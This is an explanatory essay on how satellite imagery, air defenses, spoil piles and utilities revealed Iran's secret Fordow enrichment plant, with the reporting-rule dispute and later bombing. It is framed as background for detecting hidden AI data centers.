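# The Fordow enrichment plant: how a hidden site was detected during construction, and whether a hidden data center would be

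## What Fordow is and why it was built in secret

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built in tunnels under a mountain about 20 km north of the city of Qom. The United States, Britain and France revealed it on 25 September 2009, after their intelligence services had watched the construction for years but before Iran had installed any centrifuges there. A month later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, sent inspectors inside. We can therefore compare what outsiders inferred during construction with what inspectors found in the tunnels. The comparison is also relevant to artificial intelligence. If governments ever agreed to limit the large data centers that train AI models, a state might try to build one in secret, and other states would want to know their chances of finding it before it was running.

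### Enrichment, and what 3,000 centrifuges can do

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, gives the usual thresholds: power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, highly enriched uranium is above 20 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent.

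Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a fast-spinning cylinder. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers pipe many of them into a cascade, in which each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. At Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, a cascade in 2009 had 164 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges.

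Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238. To reach 5 percent uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 860 of the uranium-238 atoms. Getting from 5 to 20 percent means removing another 105, and getting from 20 to 90 percent only about 27 more. These figures leave out the uranium-235 that real plants lose in the waste. A state with a stock of reactor-grade uranium has already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

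Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units, which account for both the amount of product and how much the plant has raised its concentration of uranium-235. By the standard formula, with waste at 0.3 percent uranium-235, a year's fuel for a large power reactor (about 20 tonnes at 3.5 percent) takes about 87,000 units. Enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, assumed to be 25 kg, takes a little under 5,000. The reactor fuel is much less enriched, but it takes about eighteen times as much work because there is so much more of it.

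The American figures show the same ratio. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, prepared for the September 2009 announcement, estimated that 3,000 centrifuges could make roughly one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year but could not keep a power reactor in fuel. It compared this with Natanz, which Iran had designed for 54,000 centrifuges to supply its reactor at Bushehr.

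Iran's actual machines performed worse than those numbers. The IAEA's November 2009 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, puts Natanz's output at 924 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in a little under a year, with 3,936 centrifuges running at the end of that period. Each centrifuge therefore produced roughly half a unit per year. At that rate, 3,000 machines would need nearly 60 years to make one year's reactor fuel. NTI cites a Federation of American Scientists calculation of 90 years.

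They would also need about three years to make enough material for a bomb if they started from natural uranium. The American estimate of one bomb a year holds if another plant has already enriched the uranium to 3.5 percent, because only about 1,350 units of enrichment work then remain. It also holds with better centrifuges, and the officials did say their estimate depended on the type and performance of the machines.

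### Why a second plant, and why a hidden one

In 2009 Natanz could produce uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, but Iran could not secretly enrich it to weapons grade there. The plant was under safeguards, the system of declarations and inspections that every state without nuclear weapons accepts when it joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. IAEA cameras and seals covered the centrifuge cascades and the stations where uranium went in and came out. Inspectors took dust samples to detect particles enriched above the declared 5 percent. They periodically checked the whole uranium stock, and they made 31 unannounced visits between March 2007 and November 2009, about one a month. To make weapons-grade uranium at Natanz, Iran would have had to expel the inspectors or else feed enriched gas back through the cascades, or re-pipe them, in view of the cameras. Either way, other governments would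 have had some warning and a known target.

A second plant that nobody knew about would remove the target and much of the warning, but not all of it, because the plant would still need uranium. One bomb takes roughly 1,200 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5 percent, and Natanz had made 1,763 kg in total by the end of October 2009. Inspectors would soon have noticed that much missing, but they would not have known where it had gone, which made a secret plant attractive to a state that wanted the option of a weapon. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, believes Fordow was meant to make weapons-grade uranium from low-enriched uranium supplied by the civilian program. He gave this view to CNN's Cotovio and Lendon in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*, drawing partly on Iranian documents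 that Israel seized in 2018.

Iran gave a different reason. In a letter to the IAEA dated 28 October 2009, it wrote that threats of military attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organizations. Because Natanz was among the threatened sites, the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the civilian nuclear agency, had asked for one of these centers so that enrichment could continue if bombs destroyed Natanz. The request went to the Passive Defence Organization, which prepares sites against attack. By Iran's account, the civilian agency received Fordow in the second half of 2007 and planned to start the plant in 2011.

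Iran's fear of an attack on Natanz was reasonable. Israel and the United States bombed both Natanz and Fordow in June 2025. Fordow's size was also plausible for a backup. Its 3,000 centrifuges were far fewer than the 54,000 planned for Natanz, but not far below the 3,936 running there in autumn 2009. The explanation accounts less well for the secrecy, because rock protects a declared plant as well as an undeclared one. Secrecy protects a plant even better than rock does, since an enemy can't bomb a site it doesn't know about, but it also keeps inspectors out. An outsider can't tell from Iran's silence whether it meant to hide Fordow from bombers or from inspectors.

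In 2009, the U.S. government assessed that Iran's civilian nuclear agency was responsible for Fordow, although the plant stood on a military base. It also stood by its earlier judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. The IAEA told Iran that it still had questions about the plant's purpose, and asked to meet the project manager and designers and to see the original drawings.

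### The site

The mountain lies within a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from Iran's regular army. It contains two halls, each with room for eight cascades. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iranian weapons programs, gives the planned total as 2,976 centrifuges, or 186 per cascade. Cotovio and Lendon report that the main halls are an estimated 80 to 90 m deep. They cite a study by Britain's Royal United Services Institute that put the reach of the largest American bunker-busting bomb at about 60 m.

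CNN's reporters saw five tunnel entrances in satellite pictures, while Iran Watch lists three major portals, perhaps because it leaves out the smaller ones. Iran Watch also says the tunnels have traps to catch blast and debris if someone bombs the portals. The site has a large support building outside the tunnels and a wide security perimeter. In October 2009, IAEA inspectors also recorded a utilities building with electricity transformers and water chillers.

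All the equipment that identified Fordow as an enrichment plant was under the rock, where it could not be seen from above. The inspectors found mounting pads for the centrifuges, pipes to link them, and cold traps, which freeze uranium gas out of the lines.

### The reporting rule

A state under safeguards must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant and submit its design, so that inspectors can check that the plant was built as declared. This check is called design information verification. Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements attached to the state's safeguards agreement, sets the deadline for submitting the design. The original version asked for it normally no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, so a state could spend years excavating, building and installing machines before reporting the plant, without breaking the rules. Modified Code 3.1 requires the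 state to report as soon as it decides to build, and to send more detail as the design develops.

Iran accepted the modified rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in March 2007. According to NTI, it did so to protest United Nations sanctions. The IAEA never accepted the withdrawal, because the two had agreed on the rule together and, in the IAEA's view, neither could cancel it alone.

Whether Iran reported Fordow late depends on whose reading of the rules is right. Iran first told the agency about the plant in a letter of 21 September 2009, four days before the three governments spoke. The plant was due to start in 2011, so the 180-day rule would not have required a report until the middle of 2010 at the earliest. If Iran is right that this rule applied, the letter was early and voluntary. If the agency is right, Iran had to report the plant when it decided to build it, which Iran says was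 in the second half of 2007, and the letter was about two years late.

Iran's date also helps its case, because it falls after Iran withdrew from the rule. Several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006, when Iran still accepted the modified version. If they were right, and if design work implies a decision to build, Iran broke the rule even on its own view of the law. The agency also seems to have the stronger general argument, since a duty to report is of little use if a state can drop it once it has something to report.

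Late reporting is still poor evidence of a weapons purpose, because Iran was also late to report an ordinary power reactor. In December 2007 the agency asked for the design of the planned reactor at Darkhovin. Iran sent it on 22 September 2009, one day after the Fordow letter, again saying that it wished to cooperate but had no obligation to do so. The U.S. government also made a legal complaint that did not depend on Code 3.1. It held that, whether or not Iran had reported Fordow, building it violated Security Council resolutions that had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend all enrichment work.

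The dispute over the rule continues. Iran later resumed applying modified Code 3.1, then stopped again on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. As of November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

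### Fordow after 2009

In June 2011 Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 20 percent at Fordow instead of the 5 percent it had first declared, and it started the plant that December. Under the 2015 nuclear deal it agreed to stop enriching uranium there for fifteen years and to keep no more than 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at the site. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, reached 20 percent in January 2021 and later went to 60 percent. By June 2025 the plant held about 2,700 centrifuges. According to *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Washington research center CSIS, the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the site on 22 June 2025, apparently aiming at the ventilation shafts. Five months later, *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and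 Faragasso, reported that soil filled the bomb holes and still blocked the tunnel entrances. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, but the IAEA's list of damage from those strikes does not include Fordow. In May 2026 Iran put berms and rocks on the access roads, apparently to slow vehicles down. Ynetnews' *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) describes a satellite image of 21 June that showed them in place and the entrances still under earth. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reports that CNN found no sign of repairs in pictures from June and July. In mid-November 2026 Reuters reported that Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025, so the state of the halls is unknown. The location of Iran's 60 percent uranium is also unknown. The IAEA put the stock at 440.9 kg on the day the 2025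 war began, and some of it was at Fordow before the bombing.

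## Air defenses and digging: how the site drew attention

Iran had kept its Natanz plant secret until 2002. American, British and French intelligence analysts assumed afterwards that it would build a second plant somewhere else, and their agencies were looking for one before they had a specific site in mind. According to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009), the site near Qom first caught their attention in 2006, when the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery there. Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, a reprinted Guardian report, places the missiles at the foot of the mountain and says that analysts tried to work out what the battery was protecting before satellite pictures began to show heavy digging and building on the mountainside.

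### Why a missile battery is a clue

Anti-aircraft missiles are hard to hide. The launchers and radar need a clear view of the sky, so crews usually set them up in the open, where satellites can photograph them. Other countries can also detect the radar's signals from a distance. No country has enough batteries to guard everything, so a government that sends one to a mountain has to leave another place without it. The batteries' locations therefore give a rough indication of which sites the government most wants to protect.

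The air defense battery near Qom drew attention to an obscure tunnel. Paul Brannan, a satellite image analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, said in IPS's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) that Iran's military had hundreds of similar tunnels. The missiles made this one more interesting than most, but they did not show what was inside, because a missile store or a command bunker would also have been worth defending. Ali Akbar Salehi, who ran Iran's civilian nuclear agency, said in Trend's *Iran put nuclear site near base in case of attack* (2009) that the site was next to a Revolutionary Guard ammunition depot. A U.S. counterterrorism official told TIME that analysts had considered several explanations. According to the French security consultant Roland Jacquard, some of them thought the site could be a decoy meant to hold Western attention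 while Iran worked somewhere else.

The decoy theory turned out to be wrong, but it addressed a real puzzle. The battery served no purpose while Fordow stayed secret, and it made the secret harder to keep. In *Iran Uses Fear of Covert Nuclear Sites to Deter Attack* (2010), the journalist Gareth Porter based a dissenting account of the whole affair on this point.

In December 2005, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, the exile group that had revealed Natanz, accused Iran of hiding nuclear work in tunnels, including a complex near Qom. Iran then moved a missile battery to the complex, even though it must have expected foreign agencies to watch any tunnel the group had named. Porter concludes that Iran wanted them to watch. He thinks it hoped to deter an attack by convincing American and Israeli planners that some of its nuclear sites were too deep to destroy and others were still undiscovered.

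Porter may well be right that Iran thought the site was compromised, but that belief would have given Iran a reason to defend the site whether or not it wanted its enemies' attention. Porter also assumed that the tunnels had no nuclear purpose in 2005, and the Iranian documents seized in 2018 contradict this.

It is unclear how much the exiles' tip contributed to the discovery. In *Iranian Resistance Unveiled Mullahs' Nuclear Site at Qom in 2005* (2009), the National Council of Resistance of Iran took credit for exposing Fordow. The timing fits, since Porter writes that systematic satellite surveillance of the site began in 2006. Satellite Imaging Corporation's *Satellite Maps Iran's Hidden Nuclear Site* also lists Iranian dissidents among the sources of information about it. But the group's original accusation was broad. Its *Iran Hides Nuclear Facilities* (2005) mentions underground facilities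 at at least 14 sites near Tehran, Isfahan and Qom. A list that long would have given analysts places to look, but little reason to pick one over the others.

Satellites that take detailed pictures cover only a small area at a time, so somebody has to choose the targets. The missile battery gave the agencies a reason to choose the mountain, and they photographed it more often after the missiles appeared, although it was still only one of several suspect sites, according to the Deccan Herald. Suspicion grew slowly. Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019) report in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* that in late 2007 one of the allied governments saw work in satellite pictures that made it consider a nuclear use more seriously.

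Commercial satellite imagery showed the air defenses by September 2009. The satellite company GeoEye (2009) photographed the site the day after the three governments' announcement. In the picture, the defense consultancy IHS Jane's identified a surface-to-air missile site, a main entrance and several smaller ones, ventilation shafts, and quarrying and construction equipment.

### How tunneling looks from above

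The digging was the other early sign. A senior U.S. intelligence official told Fox News that satellite pictures of it were one clear indication among several streams of intelligence. A tunnel is invisible from space, but the crew has to do much of the work outside.

A tunnel crew first needs a road so that drilling rigs, loaders and trucks can reach the slope. A new road appears in pictures as a strip of bare ground that runs up to a hillside and stops. The crew cuts a steep face into the slope at the end of the road and starts the tunnel there. The entrance, called the portal, has to be large enough for the trucks. Iran has been building another tunnel complex since 2020 at Pickaxe Mountain, 2 km south of Natanz, and AP reported that its four portals were each 6 m wide and 8 m tall.

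Builders often extend a tunnel entrance outwards with a roof and heap earth over it. This protects the entrance from falling rock and bombs and hides it from above, but it doesn't hide the road, and the mound may look too regular to be part of the hill.

After each round of drilling and blasting, the crew brings out the broken rock, called spoil. Trucks usually dump it close to the portal because hauling it farther takes more time and fuel. Fresh rock often differs in color from the weathered ground around it, so a new pile stands out. If the pile grows from one picture to the next, the crew is still digging.

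Later the crew lines the tunnel and fits it out. Steel, pipes and other materials fill the staging yards, which are flat areas near the portals. A concrete lining takes a lot of cement, which has to stay dry, so sheds or silos for it are another sign. Workshops, offices and buildings for electrical equipment may go up nearby.

Pictures can also show when the work is going badly. Analysts saw water flowing out of one of the Pickaxe portals month after month. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* suggests that the crew had hit unexpected geology, which would explain why Iran finished that entrance last.

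The site becomes tidier as digging ends. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) found new concrete on Pickaxe's roads and around its portals in July 2026, and smaller spoil piles. CSIS also used radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. In radar images, flat desert looks dark, while walls, vehicles and hard roads look bright. In 2026 the bright areas at Pickaxe grew and the amount of freshly exposed soil fell. CSIS concluded that Iran had probably moved from excavating to building inside the mountain. Even with six years of radar images, it could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had already put centrifuges there.

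### The public pictures of Fordow

Commercial satellites had photographed Fordow several times before the public knew what it was. After the announcement, outside analysts had to find the right mountain, and then they went back through those pictures.

On the day of the announcement, analysts had two candidate sites. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility* (2009) gives coordinates for both, about 22 km apart. Each was a tunnel complex inside a military compound, as the governments had described. The blog Ogle Earth's *Iran nuclear site candidate satellite images from 2009* (2009) overlaid pictures from 2005 and 2009 and found that one site had changed a great deal and the other hardly at all. Two days after the announcement, the institute's *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge Site Near Qom,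 Iran* (2009) used a new GeoEye picture and named the site that had changed, which was Fordow, as the more likely one. The analysts already knew that an enrichment plant existed, roughly where it was and that it was in a tunnel, but they still needed pictures from different years to choose between the two sites.

Brannan then assembled a longer series of satellite pictures in three short reports, all published in 2009. *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran* compared pictures from 2004, 2005 and 2009. Five weeks later, *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* added pictures from 2000, January 2006 and June 2007. The last report, *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, added one from June 2006.

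| Date of picture | What it shows |
|---|---|
| February 2000 | No tunnel entrances |
| 6 June 2004 | Two covered portals and a spoil pile |
| 24 March 2005 | The same portals and pile, with little progress |
| 30 January 2006 | Little difference from 2004 and 2005 |
| 10 June 2006 | No new construction |
| 19 June 2007 | Large amounts of construction material beside the portals and in a staging yard; possible cement storage in another yard |
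| January 2009 | Much more construction and excavation |
| 26–27 September 2009 | Portals and a newer excavation covered over; construction still under way |

Almost nothing visible happened at the site for two years after June 2004. Albright and Pabian's later study also describes a possible lull in major tunneling in 2004 and 2005. The June 2007 picture is the first to show renewed work, with building materials rather than a growing spoil pile. Brannan thought Iran was about to turn a small existing tunnel into a much larger industrial hall.

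Jane's noted that by September 2009 the main entrance, which had been under construction early that year, was a building that stood against the mountain and led into it. Iran was still working on the support buildings outside the tunnels, according to *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, the U.S. government's talking points for the announcement.

### The dispute over when construction began

In the autumn of 2009, this series mattered mostly for the legal question of whether Iran had decided to build Fordow before March 2007, when it dropped modified Code 3.1, the rule requiring early reporting of new nuclear facilities.

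In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), an official said that construction had begun before March 2007. The officials would not say when it began, or whether that was before President Ahmadinejad took office in August 2005. Four days later, Salehi said that his agency had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008 to begin work on the plant. In its October letter to the IAEA, Iran gave an earlier date, the second half of 2007.

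Porter, who also wrote the IPS article, suspected that the Americans had no pictures of early construction and were relying on what they believed Iran intended. His doubt was reasonable in early October, when the public series had no pictures between March 2005 and January 2009. Over the next six weeks, Brannan found pictures that filled much of that gap.

Materials were already piled up beside the portals in June 2007, which counts heavily against Salehi's date of 2008. It also counts, less strongly, against a start in the second half of 2007. Brannan's captions date the picture to 19 June, 12 days before that half began (the text of one of his reports has 17 June). He judged from the quantity of material that work must have started at least several weeks earlier, and possibly months. If Iran was counting by its own calendar, in which the year begins in March, the second half did not start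 until late September and the mismatch is larger.

The pictures do not show whether work restarted before or after Iran dropped the rule in March 2007. The last picture without new activity was taken on 10 June 2006, and the first picture with it on 19 June 2007. Work restarted between those dates, a period that includes about nine months before Iran dropped the rule and about three months after. Brannan's estimate of "several weeks, and possibly months" is too imprecise to establish whether work had restarted by March.

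The IAEA had bought its own commercial pictures and interpreted them less favorably to Iran. It wrote in its November 2009 report that there had been construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and that work had resumed in 2006 and continued since. If both the agency and Brannan were right, work resumed between June and December 2006, when Iran still accepted the stricter rule. But the agency did not publish the pictures or describe what they showed, so outsiders could not check its interpretation.

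Satellite pictures also could not show when Iran decided to build an enrichment plant at Fordow. Iran said that Fordow was one of several shelters it had already "constructed and prepared" before the civilian nuclear agency received it. On that account, the work in 2006 and early 2007 could have been the military finishing a shelter that nobody had yet assigned to enrichment. Brannan thought it very likely that the materials in the June 2007 picture were for the enrichment plant, and the speed of the work afterwards supports him. He still recognized the limits of the pictures and called on Iran to produce documents showing when it had decided to build the plant.

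A construction start before March 2007 would have helped the American case, because the legal argument about later dates was less clear than officials suggested. IPS reported that the IAEA's legal director, Johan Rautenbach, gave an opinion in March 2009 that Iran's return to the older rule was inconsistent with its obligations. But he also found it "difficult to conclude" that following the older rule was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement.

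The dispute was still unresolved at the end of 2009. On 27 November, the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 25 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to call on Iran to clarify the plant's purpose and when it was built (Crail 2009, *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*). *Figuring Out Fordow*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argued that the timing raised troubling questions but did not prove that Iran had meant to deceive the agency. That seems right to me about the timing alone, given the public evidence in 2009.

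Outsiders could date the restart only to within a year because the two pictures were taken a year apart. More frequent pictures could have narrowed that range considerably. CSIS's radar series for Pickaxe has no such gap, so a similar restart there would probably be visible within weeks.

### Estimating a tunnel from its spoil

A spoil pile allows analysts to put a rough number on the digging. They measure the area of the pile in a picture and work out its height from shadows, or from two pictures taken at different angles. The volume of the pile is larger than the volume of the tunnel, because broken rock has gaps between the pieces. Engineers allow for this with a swelling factor:

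spoil volume = length × width × height × swelling factor

For Fordow we can do the calculation in the other direction and ask how much spoil the main hall should have produced. A drawing among the documents seized in 2018 shows a hall 250 m long and 13 m wide. If we assume that it was 8 m high and that the rock swelled by half, the result is:

250 × 13 × 8 × 1.5 = 39,000 cubic meters

Spread 5 m thick, the excavated material would cover 7,800 square meters, slightly more than a soccer field, and would be easily visible from space. If the access tunnels were as wide and tall as the portals at Pickaxe, every 100 m of tunnel would add another 7,200 cubic meters.

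The traffic would be less striking. A truck that carries 10 cubic meters would need 3,900 trips to move the spoil from the hall. Over two years, that is five to six trips a day, about what one might see at a small quarry.

Measuring the same pile twice also shows how fast the crew was digging. If a pile grew by 10,000 cubic meters in three months, the crew would have been extending a Pickaxe-sized tunnel by about 1.5 meters a day. At Fordow the pile looked the same in June 2004 and March 2005, so there was probably little digging in between.

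Spoil also shows what kind of rock a mountain is made of. From 2009, an officer at the U.S. Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) studied Fordow to help the military plan how to destroy it. In DTRA's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), General Caine says the officer examined the geology, the discarded material and the origin of the construction materials. Presumably the type of rock mattered because it affects how far a bomb penetrates.

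The estimate depends on the assumed hall height and swelling factor. It falls to about 25,000 cubic meters with a height of 6 m and a factor of 1.3, and rises to about 55,000 with 10 m and 1.7. Working backward from the pile is harder, because the analyst does not know the shape of the space it came from. A pile of 39,000 cubic meters could come from Fordow's main hall, which had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, or from 540 m of plain tunnel, 6 m wide and 8 m high, for storing ammunition.

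Depth is even harder to estimate. AP reported that experts at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies estimated from spoil piles and other satellite data that the Pickaxe facility is 80 to 100 m below the surface. CSIS objects that a tunnel produces the same amount of spoil whether it runs level, upwards or downwards. The 540 m tunnel in the example would end 54 m below its entrance if it dropped one meter in every ten, but at the same height as its entrance if it were level. Analysts can use the shape of the mountain, since even a level tunnel gets deeper as the ground rises above it, but they still have to guess the tunnel's slope and route.

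Builders may also move the pile, because they need earth and rock to cover portals, level yards and make roads, and spoil is free. At Fordow, Ogle Earth saw that Iran was covering both tunnel entrances with earth in September 2009. At Pickaxe, the Institute for Science and International Security noticed that a spoil pile had shifted, probably because Iran was using it to finish a portal. A state that wanted to mislead analysts could truck the rock to a distant quarry or road project, although the trucks might also attract attention.

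Surface digging causes the opposite error, because it adds earth that didn't come from a tunnel. Geoffrey Forden, an MIT researcher, measured a bank of earth at Fordow in *Cut and Cover* (2009), which he wrote within days of the announcement. Its volume closely matched that of a large open excavation where Iran was putting up a building of about 4,180 square meters. Forden concluded that there were no tunnels. He thought Iran was building halls in open pits and would then bury them under less than 5 meters of soil. He calculated that the large hall could hold 2,900 centrifuges.

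A month later, inspectors went into the tunnels and found that the plant was being built for about 3,000 centrifuges. Forden's estimate was almost exactly right, but he had measured the wrong building, probably the large support one. He may have been right that the earth in the bank came from the hole, but that did not rule out other rock from elsewhere on the site. His centrifuge estimate was close only by coincidence. He allowed about 1.4 square meters of floor per machine, and at that density the hall in the seized drawing would have held only about 2,250.

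He also misread the two small structures in the 2005 picture as halls that Iran was about to bury. Brannan correctly identified what appear to be the same structures as covered tunnel entrances. The pile of rock beside them made the enrichment plant harder to measure, because Iran had dug out that rock by June 2004, at least two years before the visible restart. Counting only newer spoil would miss any part of the plant that used the older tunnels, but counting all of it might include tunnels that Iran had dug for something else.

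## Ventilation, electricity and cooling at an underground plant

A finished underground plant still needs fresh air, electricity and a way to get rid of heat, and builders can't put all the equipment for these under the rock. At Fordow, the air shafts were visible more than a year before the three governments revealed the plant, and the United States dropped its bombs on them in 2025.

### What a working tunnel needs from outside

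An underground plant needs ventilation as soon as digging starts, because blasting fills the tunnel with dust and toxic gas, and diesel loaders add exhaust. A common rule in mining is to supply about 0.06 cubic meters of fresh air a second for each kilowatt of diesel engine power, so a 200 kW loader needs 12 cubic meters a second. A hundred workers, at 10 liters a second each, need only 1 cubic meter a second. Operators of an enrichment plant must also be able to clear the air after a leak, because uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture to form poisonous hydrogen fluoride.

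Fans can ventilate a short tunnel through its portals. Larger complexes usually also have shafts, so that fresh air enters by one route and stale air leaves by another, even when the blast doors are shut. From above, a shaft under construction looks like a pit on the slope with its own track and heap of rock. The finished shaft head is only a grille, a hood or a concrete box, which builders can hide under a roof or a mound if they leave an opening for the air.

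Electricity arrives by overhead line or buried cable. Transformers reduce the voltage, and because they give off heat, they usually stand in a fenced yard or a ventilated building outside. A plant that can't tolerate a power cut, such as one running centrifuges, also needs standby generators, which have fuel tanks and exhaust pipes. Iran Watch names a sudden loss of power as one likely cause of damage to the centrifuges that were running when Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025.

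Almost all the electricity used in a tunnel turns into heat there, and the rock absorbs little of it. Fordow's main hall, if it was 8 m high, has about 10,500 square meters of wall, floor and ceiling. After a year with the hall 15 degrees warmer than the mountain, the rock would be taking up less than 100 kW. Air or water has to carry away the rest. For air, the flow is:

airflow = heat / (air density × specific heat of air × temperature rise)

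For one megawatt of heat and air that warms by 15 degrees on its way through, this gives:

1,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 15) = 55 cubic meters per second

If the air moved at 8 m per second, it would need a shaft about 3 m across. Water needs much less space. If the water warms by 10 degrees, 24 liters a second remove a megawatt of heat, and a pipe 12 cm wide can carry that flow. Engineers therefore often cool large heat loads with water and put chillers outside. These are large refrigerators that cool the returning water and release the heat into the air.

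The width of a shaft is therefore a poor guide to how much heat a plant produces. A shaft may be wide because it had to ventilate the diesel engines that dug the tunnel, and a plant that produces a lot of heat may have only a narrow shaft because it removes the heat through pipes.

### What was visible at Fordow

Four days after the American strike, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, showed reporters a picture of three holes in the mountain. According to the transcript DTRA published, he described them as a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side, and gave the date June 2008.

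June 2008 is probably when a satellite took the picture, which the agency's officer saw later. Defense Daily's *DTRA Scrutinized Fordow for More Than 16 Years* treats the date as the time by which the agency was already studying the site, but the officer was not briefed on Fordow until 2009. If the picture was taken in June 2008, the shafts were visible fifteen months before the announcement and a year after building materials had appeared beside the portals.

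Cotovio and Lendon describe pictures from 2009 of a crew still excavating what experts believe was a ventilation shaft. More recent pictures show that Iran later concealed and camouflaged it. Jane's had already labeled ventilation shafts in the September 2009 picture, so the camouflage came too late to keep their location secret.

The utilities building, with its transformers and water chillers, suggests that Iran planned to remove much of the heat with water. The IAEA reported after its October 2009 inspection that crews had installed water pipes, cables and electrical cabinets in the tunnels but had not connected them. The plant had no centrifuges while the three governments were watching its construction, so it used no electricity for enrichment and gave off no heat from it. An outsider could at most have seen equipment for a future load. Transformers and chillers suggest machines that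 run steadily, but a communications center or a machine shop would need them too.

Officials and reporters who have publicly described the discovery cite the air defenses and the digging. None of them says that a power line or a ventilation shaft exposed the site, though analysts may have used such clues in secret. Caine said that the DTRA officer studied the shafts, the electrical systems and the environmental controls, but the officer started about three years after intelligence agencies began watching the mountain.

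### How much power 3,000 centrifuges use

We can estimate the plant's consumption once running:

electricity use = number of centrifuges × watts per machine + auxiliaries

The uncertain figure is the power each centrifuge uses. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, uses 200 watts for the P-2, a Pakistani centrifuge, but Iran's IR-1 is a copy of the older P-1. According to Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, the P-1 has a rotor wall speed of 350 m per second and does 2 to 3 separative work units a year, compared with 485 m per second and 5 to 6 units for the P-2. Since the IR-1 is slower, 200 watts is probably too high for it.

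A second method gives a lower figure. *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (Bernstein, 2001) gives 2,400 kWh per separative work unit for gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers, and about a tenth of that for centrifuges. At that rate, a P-1 that did 2.5 units a year would use 600 kWh a year, an average of about 70 watts. This may be too low for the IR-1, because the ratio describes centrifuge plants in general and Iran's machines were inefficient.

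At 200 watts each, 3,000 centrifuges need 600 kW. The plant also has vacuum pumps, chillers, fans, lights and converters that supply the motors with high-frequency current. If this equipment uses as much power as the centrifuges, which is a guess, the total is 1.2 MW. At 70 watts per centrifuge, the same assumption gives about 0.4 MW.

Even the higher figure is small for a national electricity system. A plant that drew 1.2 MW all year would use 10.5 million kWh. Based on figures in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, that is about what 2,800 average Iranians use, or 0.003 percent of the country's consumption. At 20,000 volts, a common voltage for local lines in Iran, the current would be about 35 amps. A line on ordinary poles can carry that, so the plant would not need a large substation.

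The power supply also would not have to change much when the digging ended. A tunnel-boring machine can use a megawatt by itself. Builders who use drills and explosives need less power, but they still run fans, pumps and compressors, so an analyst would expect a modest power line at a tunnel site whatever the tunnel is for.

An enrichment plant could even do without a power line. Kemp writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), in a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator. By contrast, the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. If Fordow drew 1.2 MW from generators that burn a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour,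 it would need 7,200 liters of fuel a day. One 30,000-liter tanker truck about every four days could supply that, and would hardly stand out on a military base.

### What sensors can pick up

American agencies have worked on this problem for decades. The National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, posted 41 records on underground facilities in March 2012 and later added 21 more. There may be more than 10,000 such sites worldwide, according to the blog beSpacific, which cites the collection.

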